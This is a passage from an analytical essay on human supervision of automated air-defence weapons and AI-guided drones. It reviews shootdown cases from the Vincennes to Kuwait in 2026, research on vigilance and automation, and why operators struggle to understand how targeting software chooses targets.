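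The crew's beliefs also became the first official account. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had announced that the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor. It was inside the corridor, a little over three miles from the centre line.

#### The view from USS Sides

The Sides was about 18 miles away and did not have Aegis. Its crew saw the plane climbing and read a civilian-type IFF code. Two of them judged it to be an Iranian flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca and said they had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember being told. An observer described people in the control room shouting about a commercial aircraft. The captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, decided that the plane was no threat and turned his attention to another aircraft.

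Bode and Watts contrast the two ships, but the ships differed in more than their equipment, so the Sides's simpler systems may not explain why its crew read the evidence correctly. The Sides was not fighting off boats, and the airliner was going to pass it at a distance instead of flying straight at it. Its captain also relied partly on the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, so he did not have to be sure that the plane was an airliner. We therefore can't conclude that the Vincennes would have held fire without Aegis, even though the Sides shows that a crew could read the evidence correctly that morning.

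### MH17 and PS752

On 17 July 2014, a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people aboard. According to the international investigators whom Bode and Watts cite, the launcher came from Russia and fired from territory held by pro-Russian separatists. Russia denies involvement.

A Buk battery normally includes a vehicle with a large search radar, a command vehicle and one or more launch vehicles. In this case the launch vehicle was apparently operating alone in a field. Its crew would have seen a symbol on a screen but would have had no connection to the civilian air traffic system. Steve Zaloga, an expert on Russian weapons, said that such a crew knows only that "a target is travelling at 33,000 ft".

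The Buk's IFF equipment would not have shown whether the target was civilian or military, because an airliner would not have identified itself as friendly. The operators had to tell civilian planes from military ones themselves. The older Buk models were designed for a war against NATO, in which civilian traffic was hardly a concern. Separatists had shot down more than ten Ukrainian military aircraft in the region over the previous four weeks, and some experts believe the crew mistook the airliner for a military transport. Ukraine had left the airspace open at the airliner's altitude, and airlines were still using it.

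The automation's contribution is unknown. Bode and Watts report that the Buk may have been in automatic or semi-automatic mode. They also quote Zaloga saying that "it's all automatic after the launch starts", but this describes the missile's flight, not who or what selected the target. The better-supported explanation is that the operators used one part of the weapon without the parts that would have given them more information about what was in the sky.

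On 8 January 2020, an Iranian crew fired two missiles from a Tor-M1 air defence system at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737, over Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Hours earlier, Iran had attacked two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and it expected retaliation. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, an Iranian air defence commander, said that the crew had received several warnings of approaching cruise missiles and that the operator had mistaken the airliner for one.

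Hajizadeh said the operator tried to get permission to fire but could not get through, because of either jamming or heavy network traffic, and had about ten seconds to decide. The Tor-M1 is a self-contained vehicle that usually has no connection to a country's wider radar network, so the crew probably had incomplete information about nearby civilian flights.

Bode and Watts could not establish which mode the crew used. One expert they quote thought that an inexperienced crew might have launched by accident in automatic mode. But Bode and Watts find manual operation more likely, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software should not have classified it as one. This inference depends on Hajizadeh's account. Iranian officials had at first called a missile strike "scientifically" impossible, and they had reason to blame one operator's mistake rather than the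 decision to keep airliners flying. But if his account is right, the operator made the choice and the automation did not pick out the airliner.

### USS Gettysburg

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman from an attack on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. Both crew members ejected and survived. The ship had mistaken the jet for an incoming missile, according to The Washington Times (2025). The ship also narrowly missed a second F/A-18, whose crew felt the turbulence as the missile passed and watched it fall into the sea.

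Like the Vincennes, the Gettysburg had Aegis and a crew under unfamiliar pressure. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the carrier group had entered the Red Sea seven days before the shootdown. It had launched its first strikes just hours before, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. The cruiser's crew therefore had to distinguish missiles from friendly jets returning at the same time.

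In a statement reported by Janes, the Navy blamed too little training with the rest of the carrier group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for crew members speaking up, and persisting, when they think a superior is making a mistake. On the Vincennes, the officer who suggested that the aircraft was commercial did so only once, and was answered with a raised hand.

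Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the 152-page investigation, describes a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for warning that a target may be friendly, but commanders recognised the danger too late to use it. Equipment clearly played some part, but the Navy emphasised organisational causes. This makes the case different from the Tornado shootdown, in which the Patriot crew accepted a machine's wrong classification.

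### Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026, three days into the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15Es. All six crew members survived. US Central Command said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had fired by mistake while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. It did not specify the weapon, though many readers would take "air defenses" to mean missiles launched from the ground.

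Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) said a Patriot was generally suspected and treated the incident as a warning about automated weapons. But it also mentioned a newspaper report that blamed a Kuwaiti fighter, and it raised the question of why Patriot's software would confuse an F-15 with a ballistic missile.

The fighter now looks more likely. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who said at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible, and The EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* (2026) quotes a separate report based on three sources. The visible damage also fits a missile that struck from behind, according to Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances*. However, neither government had confirmed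 the weapon, and both said they were still investigating.

In June, Iranian state television interviewed three pilots who claimed that their raid on an American base in Kuwait had caused the confusion. They too said that a Kuwaiti fighter had shot down the F-15s (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*). They had an interest in taking credit, so their story adds little to the other evidence.

If an F/A-18 did fire, a pilot was responsible for the shot, not an operator supervising an automated air defence system. The pilot would still have depended on radar and IFF, and one of those may have failed. But the incident wouldn't show whether a crew can supervise a weapon like Patriot. It might instead show how easily people shoot at friendly aircraft even when no automatic mode is involved.

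### What can failures prove?

Bode and Watts believe that the human-machine problems in the five shootdowns they studied are typical of similar cases, including Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983. But a Soviet fighter pilot shot down that airliner, so it is a poor match for the same reason that the Kuwait case probably is.

A collection of failures cannot show how often operators fail. Fogarty noted that more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Persian Gulf every week in 1988, and American warships let almost all of them pass. The day before the Vincennes fired, USS Halsey warned away a potentially threatening Iranian F-14. Such decisions rarely prompt an investigation, but one would need to count them to know how well operators distinguish threats from harmless aircraft.

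A list of mistaken shots also leaves out cases where a crew should have fired and didn't. The captain of the USS Stark held fire, and 37 sailors died. A change that makes crews slower to shoot could save an airliner but also lead to the loss of a ship, and a study of shootdowns alone would not show the second effect.

The public evidence does not settle which operating mode was in use on the Buk that shot down MH17 or the Tor-M1 that shot down PS752, so it is unclear what kind of error occurred. In automatic mode, the operator may have failed to stop the system from attacking a target it had chosen. In semi-automatic mode, the operator may have approved a bad recommendation. If the crew picked the target themselves, the original error may have been theirs. These possibilities call for different remedies.

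Factors other than automation may also explain these shootdowns. The Vincennes had never been in combat before that day, and its air defence coordinator was inexperienced. The crew that shot down MH17 apparently operated without most of its battery, the Tor-M1 crew expected an attack at any moment, and the Navy found fault with the Gettysburg's training. Any of these problems might have led to a mistaken shootdown even with a much less automated weapon.

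Bode and Watts answer the point about high alert by arguing that combat pressure is "the default situation in times of war", which is when militaries use these weapons. It is therefore no excuse that an operator would have managed in calmer conditions. They also consider good training necessary but insufficient.

This is a good argument about what to demand of a weapon, because human supervision is a weak safeguard if it works only when nobody is under attack. But the argument does not show that automation caused the failures. Crews of less automated weapons also fight under pressure and might do worse, particularly against many missiles at once. To isolate the effect of automation, one would have to compare crews who were under the same pressure but used weapons with different levels of automation.

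The Vincennes case is enough to show that requiring a human decision does not guarantee that anyone will use the available information to make it. A person had to approve the shot, the correct altitude was on the consoles, and the radar had tracked the plane for seven minutes, yet the crew shot down an airliner. Experiments can test whether automation makes such failures more likely, because researchers can vary the machine and keep the rest of the task the same.

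## Why is it hard to supervise a weapon that mostly runs itself?

Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied people who monitor machines, mostly at radar screens, in industrial plants and in cockpits. Much of their research suggests that the job itself is easy to fail at, even for capable and conscientious people.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about process plants where computers had taken over much of the routine control. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can and leave operators the tasks they couldn't automate. Usually those tasks are watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. Both depend on skill and knowledge that people acquire by running the process themselves, which they no longer do. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take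 over, because something has usually already gone wrong.

Computers are used for these decisions because they decide faster than people and take more into account, so an operator watching for faults can't check each decision as it is made. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement wasn't good enough to do the job, it is unclear on what grounds the operator should overrule the computer. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Bode and Watts, writing 38 years later, called the air defence operator's role "impossibly complex".

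This argument is strongest when the operator knows only what the computer knows. An operator with outside information, such as a report that friendly jets are returning, can catch a misclassified track without repeating the computer's calculations.

Bainbridge drew on earlier research and industrial experience and did not run an experiment. Other researchers have tested parts of the argument, some more thoroughly than others.

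### Attention during a long watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a 2025 review. In the laboratory, he had people watch a pointer moving around a clock-like dial and report when it occasionally moved two steps at once. They missed more of these double steps after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

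Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Patriot crews work shifts many times longer than that.

Kelley, Hayes and colleagues tested 22 US soldiers at a simulated drone operator's station (*Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, 2020). The soldiers watched a map of friendly and enemy symbols, pressing one key when a symbol changed and another when a threat appeared. They spent two hours on a slow version with four events a minute and two hours on a busy version with 19. In the slow version, they responded correctly about 92% of the time in the first 15 minutes, 88% in the next 15 and roughly 80% after that. They averaged about 91% in the busy version.

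The statistical support for this difference is weak. The decline in the slow version only just reached significance, and a combined analysis of the two versions showed no significant effect. On the second day, the soldiers' accuracy also slipped in the busy version.

*Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wohleber and colleagues, 2019) used a task closer to a weapon operator's. Each of 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours. Among other duties, they checked images in which software had marked the tanks it classified as enemy. They had 20 seconds to confirm or change the software's recommendation on whether to authorise a strike. Friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in dimensions and gun length. The recommendations were right 87% of the time for about half the students and 60% for the rest.

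With the less reliable software, the students' accuracy was fairly stable for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when they could see on the map that the mission was nearly over. With the more reliable software, the main dip lasted about half an hour. The decline came later than in Mackworth's work, perhaps because the students kept switching between tasks. Wohleber and colleagues also describe an earlier drone experiment in which the decline disappeared when people who spotted a threat could destroy it themselves with a mouse. Having something to do seems to help people stay alert, and the operator of a weapon in automatic mode has little to do.

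Researchers still disagree about why people miss more signals as a watch goes on. They may get worse at telling a signal from the background, demand stronger evidence before reporting one, or stop attending to the screen. Klein and Feltmate note that recent work has challenged the first explanation. The right remedy depends on the cause, because a clearer display might help an operator who can't tell two tracks apart but would do little for one who has looked away.

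### Too little to do, then too much

An air defence crew can switch within a minute between underload, having so little to do that their readiness fades, and overload, having more to do than they can attend to. Bainbridge explained that automation encourages this because it takes away the easy parts of the work and can make the difficult parts harder. A weapon that handles the routine tracks leaves its operator idle for most of a shift, but the operator must still deal with the ambiguous tracks, and in combat several may arrive at once.

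Kelley and colleagues' slow version is an example of underload. *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation* (2020) describes an experiment on overload in which 101 students each controlled several simulated drones under different levels of demand. Wohleber and colleagues report that when the researchers made such a mission very demanding, participants tended to judge the images less accurately, leave more of them unexamined and make less use of the automation meant to help them.

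People's performance may decline even during a short watch. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 participants steer to follow a moving target in a driving simulator while responding to some signals and ignoring others. Parts of their performance declined within about 12 minutes. Rann and Almor concluded that overload, boredom and changing motivation all contributed.

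These experiments suggest that having too little to do and having too much can both hurt performance. A sudden jump from one to the other is plausibly worse than either, but none of the experiments reproduced hours of near silence followed by a sudden rush.

### Losing the picture

Bainbridge noted that plant operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. In that time they formed conclusions and predictions that they could use when something changed. An operator who has only been monitoring may lack these and have to start from the raw readings.

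Endsley's definition of situational awareness divides this picture into three levels. Suppose a radar screen shows a track 30 kilometres from an air base. It is flying towards the base at 900 kilometres an hour, losing height, and has not answered the IFF query.

- *Perception* is noticing these facts: the distance, the speed, the falling altitude and the missing reply.
- *Comprehension* is understanding what they mean together. An operator who knows that a pair of friendly jets is due back, and that IFF equipment sometimes fails, will realise that this could be one of them.
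- *Projection* is foreseeing what comes next. At this speed, the object will reach the base in two minutes. If it is a jet coming in to land, it should slow down and line up with the runway before then, so the operator knows what to look for.

An operator can read every number correctly without understanding what the numbers mean. This is more likely when the operator only monitors the weapon, because watching gives them less reason to work out the meaning.

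In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this idea with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, made navigation decisions with varying degrees of human control, and then failed. How much control participants kept made a major difference, and those with lower situational awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris concluded that participants most likely lost situational awareness because they shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

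More recently, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) measured the delay. In the experiment, 204 students acted as air traffic controllers in a simulator for three half-hour sessions. For half the students, software highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would come too close. For the other half, the software found the conflicts and resolved them by sending one aircraft higher. In both groups, the software missed six of the 30 conflicts, and the students had to catch those themselves. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to fix a missed conflict.

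They were mainly slower, and did not miss significantly more conflicts. The students with the more active role raised more false alarms by treating aircraft that would have passed safely as conflicts. A more active role is therefore also dangerous, because an air defence crew that made the equivalent error could attack a harmless aircraft.

Griffiths and colleagues were following up a 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of 18 experiments. The meta-analysis found that as machines do more of a task, routine performance improves and workload tends to fall, but people lose awareness of the situation and perform worse when they have to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The harm was greatest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In an air defence system, the line between those two functions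 roughly separates semi-automatic from automatic mode.

### Skills that go unused

An operator who understands the situation again still has to know what to do. Bainbridge argued that physical skills, especially fine control and timing, deteriorate without use, and that people retrieve knowledge more easily if they use it often. In studies Bainbridge cited, experienced plant operators moved a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while inexperienced ones repeatedly overshot the target in both directions. Bainbridge suggested that an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may have become inexperienced.

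The evidence on skill loss is weaker than the evidence on attention or awareness. The skill studies compared people with different amounts of experience and did not follow the same people as their skills faded. Some loss is reasonable to expect, but the studies do not show how quickly a weapon operator's skills would decline or which would decline first.

Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would never acquire manual skills. Former manual operators, who still had those skills, supervised the automated plants of the early 1980s. This second problem fits Patriot better, since many of the soldiers Hawley described had acquired little skill by the time they left the consoles. The skills they lacked were more mental than physical, such as judging an ambiguous track without relying on the computer's label.

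To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. A battery's crew can't practise on real missiles, so a simulator is the realistic choice. But a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems as well as set responses. The best automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

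### What a short window does

These losses matter most when time is short. The time an operator has to decide is what remains of the window after noticing the problem, regaining the picture and carrying out the action:

*time to decide = window − (noticing + reorienting + acting)*

Suppose a weapon in automatic mode will fire at a track in 60 seconds unless the operator stops it. In this made-up example, an operator who has only been monitoring the machine needs 12 seconds longer than one who has been following the air traffic closely, about the delay that Griffiths and colleagues measured.

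| | Following the traffic | Only monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the track needs attention | 5 s | 10 s |
| Reorienting | 8 s | 15 s |
| Acting | 5 s | 5 s |
| Left to decide in a 60-second window | 42 s | 30 s |
| Left to decide in a 30-second window | 12 s | 0 s |

If a minute is available, the delay takes up less than a third of the monitoring operator's time to decide, and the operator may still manage a radio call, but if only 30 seconds are available, the same delay takes up all the time to decide. Halving the window more than halves the time to decide because the other steps take as long as before. The fastest close-in weapons respond in about six seconds, which would leave even the better-prepared operator in this example no time to decide.

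The 12 seconds is the difference between more and less automation for students directing simulated air traffic. A trained crew's delay could therefore be shorter or longer, but the same subtraction applies.

Running out of time in semi-automatic mode would spare a friendly jet but leave the crew exposed to a real missile.

According to Bainbridge, operators who have some time to respond to an emergency can gain more time by practising a response until it is automatic. This works only if the response is safe, and Patriot crews before 2003 had practised engaging early. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automated response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge thought they should not build the plant. This advice is harder to apply to air defence, because a ship without an automatic weapon may still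 face incoming missiles.

### When automation helps

Automation usually does what its designers want when it works properly. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people performed a control task, sharing the work with a machine in various ways, and in normal operation they benefited most when the machine carried out actions. This supports automating tasks such as aiming a gun or guiding a missile, but it doesn't settle who should choose the target.

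Operators also don't lose awareness as consistently as the lumberjack analogy implies. Of the eleven experiments in the meta-analysis that measured awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it improved. Cummings and Mitchell studied people controlling several simulated drones and found that operators' ways of thinking through the task held up fairly well as automation increased, as long as workload was low.

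The most relevant counter-evidence comes from *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), in which participants in a simulated submarine had to classify nearby vessels, mark how close each would come and dive when necessary. One group classified vessels without help, one received recommendations, and one had software that did the classifying. The fully automated group had a lower workload than the unaided group. It also did no worse on the other tasks, had no less situational awareness and did no worse when it had to resume manual work.

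But late in the task, the software began to misclassify vessels. The group using full automation was less likely to notice than the group receiving recommendations, and just after the failure it classified vessels less accurately than the group without automation. Full automation could be a good choice when someone else will announce a fault, but it is a poor fit for a weapon operator whose main job is to catch the machine's errors.

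It is uncertain how far these results carry over to combat. Most of the experiments used students, and none exposed participants to enemy fire. Real crews have more training and stronger reasons to stay alert. Wohleber and colleagues report the objection that people in real monitoring jobs often get breaks, and that dull laboratory displays may themselves cause the boredom. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments on levels of automation can predict performance in any reasonably complex system.

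Other differences suggest that the problem is worse outside the laboratory. Even Kelley and colleagues' slow version had an event every 15 seconds, and they thought that real operations were often quieter. In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, the software missed one conflict in five, so participants were often reminded to check it. A weapon that makes mistakes much less often gives its crew fewer reminders. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of research on supervising machines, describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and step in effectively. Making a weapon's software more accurate may therefore make its remaining errors harder for the operator to catch.

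## Why can operators not tell how a weapon chose its target?

An operator who suspects that a weapon has picked the wrong target needs some idea of how it chose it. Even alert crews with enough time can lack this, for four main reasons. The weapon may follow more rules than anyone can keep in mind, or it may have changed modes without the operator noticing. Its developers may know of a weakness and never tell the crew. And if the software learned to recognise targets from example pictures, nobody wrote its criteria down. Training and clearer displays can help a lot with unnoticed mode changes and unreported weaknesses, but much less with learned recognition, which is now spreading through small attack drones.

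### More rules than anyone can keep in mind

Engineers wrote the rules Patriot uses to classify a track, so somebody with the code and the recorded data could trace any label back to its causes, but a crew with a minute to decide can't. Each added yes-or-no criterion also doubles the number of possible combinations of answers. A system with 10 criteria has 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and one with 20 has more than a million, so developers can't test them all. Each of Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles may have looked sensible alone, but a friendly jet descending towards its base met all of them at once.

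Operators can more easily tell how a weapon chose its target when it follows simpler rules. The Dutch peace organisation PAX points out in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that some older defensive weapons have fixed and fairly simple target profiles, such as projectiles in the sky, so their operators are more likely to understand what might trigger them. The operators are also on site, so they can notice a change and switch the weapon off. This description fits a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles better than it fits Patriot, which has to distinguish missiles from aircraft.

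### Modes and changes that go unnoticed

In mode confusion, the operator believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another, so a familiar action has an unexpected effect. One example is the order to ready Patriot's launchers before the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003. Machines can also change something on their own, as when the computer on USS Vincennes gave the airliner a new track number. In both cases, an operator who knew exactly how the software classified targets could still have been misled, because the operator also needed to know what the machine was doing at that moment.

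Loitering munitions, expendable drones that wait over an area and destroy a target by crashing into it, can have many modes. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) lists the modes that the Polish company WB Group advertises for its Warmate. It can follow a set route, circle an area, fly straight in the direction of its camera, or dive slowly while the operator selects a target. It also has a "fully autonomous attack mode" for a target already selected.

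The most important change in control often comes just before impact. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) cites a Ukrainian ministry's description of long-range drones that switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach. If the video freezes around that time, the operator needs to know whether the drone has already locked on to something. A clear signal on the display can show this if it arrives before the link fails.

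### Weaknesses that never reach the crew

Sometimes other people know where the software fails but the operators don't, as with Patriot's misclassified tracks before 2003. Short training could cause the same problem with drones. Ukrainian soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. This helps an army short of soldiers, but half an hour is enough to teach someone how to lock on to a target and not much about when the lock is likely to be wrong. Developers also choose small models that they can retrain quickly as the battlefield changes, so a crew's experience with one version may not apply to the next.

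Public information is a poor substitute for knowing how a weapon works. Writing for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in 2023, Bode and Watts warned that much of what outsiders know about loitering munitions comes from a few sources, often linked to the manufacturers. Accounts of the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter made by the Turkish company STM, conflict, for example. In 2018, STM promoted it as an autonomous attack drone. In 2021, a United Nations panel wrote that forces in Libya had used "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", programmed to attack without a data link to the operator. After worldwide news coverage, STM said that an operator carries out every strike and that the drone is autonomous only in navigation.

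Bode and Watts think that STM most likely changed its description of the drone rather than the drone itself. They also note that the panel did not say whether the Kargu-2 had been in autonomous or manual mode, or whether its strikes had killed anyone. Soldiers presumably get better documents than the public does, but anyone who relied on the company's marketing would have had two incompatible descriptions of the same weapon.

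### Criteria that nobody wrote down

With learned image recognition, even the developers can't state the rule the program uses. They collect pictures that people have labelled "tank", "truck" and so on, and feed them to a program containing a very large number of adjustable values. At first the program's answers are close to random. After each batch of pictures, a training procedure compares the answers with the labels and shifts every value slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds the answers are mostly right, but the finished program contains only the adjusted values, not a written rule such as "a tank has tracks and a gun".

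When the drone's camera supplies a new picture, the program treats it as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. Early layers of calculation respond to simple features such as edges, and later layers respond to combinations of them. The last layer produces a raw score for each class the program knows. A common formula then turns the raw scores into percentages that add up to 100:

*confidence in a class = e^(score of that class) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes*

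Suppose a recogniser can sort images into only three classes. It processes a clear picture of a tank and then a picture of a debris pile, which belongs to none of the three.

| Class | Tank: score | Tank: confidence | Debris: score | Debris: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 4 | 84.4% | 1 | 93.6% |
| Truck | 2 | 11.4% | −2 | 4.7% |
| Tractor | 1 | 4.2% | −3 | 1.7% |

The debris gets a much lower raw score for "tank" than the real tank does, but its confidence is higher because the formula only compares the known classes with one another. The debris resembles a truck or a tractor even less than it resembles a tank. Developers can add a "background" class or a check for unfamiliar pictures. Both help, but developers have to build them from examples and can't collect examples of everything a drone might fly over.

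A confidence score can still be useful under familiar conditions. If a recogniser is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the objects it labels with 90% confidence are what the label says. Developers can check this only on the pictures they have. Snow, smoke, dusk or a new kind of camouflage can change the picture enough that the 90% figure is no longer accurate. The program may also have learned a shortcut. If most of the tanks in its training pictures stood in open fields, an open field may help raise the score for "tank".

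Bode and Watts describe the same two problems using other researchers' terms. A weapon that depends on training data can be "brittle", meaning it works reliably only in surroundings like those in the data. The "black box" problem is that an operator can see what the system does without understanding why it does that instead of something else.

CSIS lists decoys, camouflage, fog, rain, snow, darkness and dense cities among the conditions that make target recognition less reliable in Ukraine. In the same study, CSIS also credits AI with countering decoys that fool the human eye. These claims can both be true, since software may recognise a type of inflatable tank that was in its training data and miss a new type. But the operator can't easily tell which type is on the screen.

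A correct label may also leave out what matters most. CSIS describes ZIR, a Ukrainian targeting kit that distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks. The label "minivan" does not indicate who is inside.

### What changes between launch and impact

Understanding the recogniser matters more because operators do not always know what it will encounter. They can launch many loitering munitions without knowing exactly where or when the attack will take place. Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy and Harop illustrate two ways of handling this uncertainty.

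The Harpy, which dates from the 1980s and 1990s, attacks air defence radars. Its users choose an area and the radar frequencies to search for, and the weapon can then find a matching radar and dive on it without supervision. If the radar switches off, the Harpy can break off and resume circling. An operator may understand this very simple targeting rule perfectly and still not know which radar the weapon will attack. The Harpy can stay in the air for nine hours, and its radio-frequency seeker does not detect people who have gathered near the radar since launch.

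The later Harop has a camera and a two-way data link. After choosing the area, the operator needs the link to redirect the weapon in flight, to inspect the target on video and then order the attack, and to call off the attack during the dive.

| | Harpy | Harop | Small drone with terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person chooses | An area and radar frequencies | An area, then a target seen on video | Usually a target seen on video |
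| What the weapon does alone | Finds a matching radar and attacks it | Flies to the area and tracks the chosen target | Follows the target over the last stretch |
| After the last human decision | Up to nine hours | The end of the dive | Seconds, without a chance to abort if the link is gone |

*Terminal guidance* means software steers the drone over the last part of its flight. The Hornet, a Ukrainian drone described in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, can strike at 200 kilometres an hour, covering the last kilometre in 18 seconds. Much less can change in 18 seconds than in nine hours, which is a good reason not to treat all self-guiding weapons alike. But a car driving at 50 kilometres an hour covers 250 metres in that time, enough to bring it into the blast.

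Militaries want terminal guidance largely because it keeps working after jamming cuts the link to the operator. The weapon is therefore most likely to act alone when the operator can no longer see or correct its mistakes.

### Claims and observed use in Ukraine

Most figures for how well this works come from people who build or use the drones. CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Drones can reportedly lock on to a target from about a kilometre away in combat. These figures measure whether the drone arrived, often within a "reasonable radius" of the target, but not how often the object was what the operator or the software took it for.

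The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, was more sceptical. Its report *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale as of early June 2025. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years told journalists in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw". Cameras on small drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres, half the distance in the CSIS study, and the drones had trouble following moving targets. Guidance worked better on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

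It also describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The software may have mistaken the debris for the vehicle, lost track of the vehicle, or failed in some other way. Viewers can't tell which from the footage, and the operator may not have known either.

According to the newsletter Trench Art, AI targeting spread widely on short-range Ukrainian drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. People still do most of the flying. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, the Norwegian journalist Valle (2026) reported in June that pilots flew the drones manually while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last part of the flight. Litnarovych, in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, says this last part covers several hundred metres.

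Claims of full autonomy need more care. In June 2026, the headline of Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) announced that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time. The manufacturer who supplied the technology called it a test and said his side had never used it more widely. The Institute for the Study of War relayed a Ukrainian expert's report of a Russian drone that selected its own targets and needed no operator's approval. The expert reported 30 to 50 launches a day, in test groups of two to six. If the report is accurate, the trial was large, but outsiders could hardly verify from wreckage what an operator had approved. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports a warning from Ukraine's president that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

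The more common arrangement already weakens the operator's check. Videos of the Hornet show a red square around a potential target. *«Знайшов – уразив»*, a report by Мартищенко for Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, quotes someone delighted that the AI can mark a target a kilometre away that "you may not even see". This makes the drone more useful, but a person who can't make out the object can't judge whether the square is around the right thing. A pilot quoted in The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* said he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank some 20 kilometres away without such guidance.

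### Does an explanation help?

The usual remedy for opaque software is to show the operator the software's reasons or its uncertainty. The Australian defence research agency DST Group defines this *transparency* as the operator's awareness of the actions, decisions, behaviour and intention of an autonomous agent, meaning a program that plans or acts on a person's behalf.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea with people directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a best plan and a backup. One display showed only the plans, another added the agent's reasoning, and a third also showed predicted outcomes and how uncertain they were. In three of every eight missions, the plan recommended as best was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's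 intent. As the display showed more, participants performed better and trusted the agent more, with no increase in response time or workload.

Other experiments based on the same theory of transparency mostly agree. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) tested two interfaces, one for infantry working with a ground robot and one for managing a team of vehicles, and found that participants' trust matched the agent's reliability better as transparency increased. Showing uncertainty had mixed effects. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), it improved performance but seemed to make an interface less pleasant to use. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that it did not increase trust any further. This is not necessarily a failure, because showing uncertainty should lower trust in some cases and raise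 it in others.

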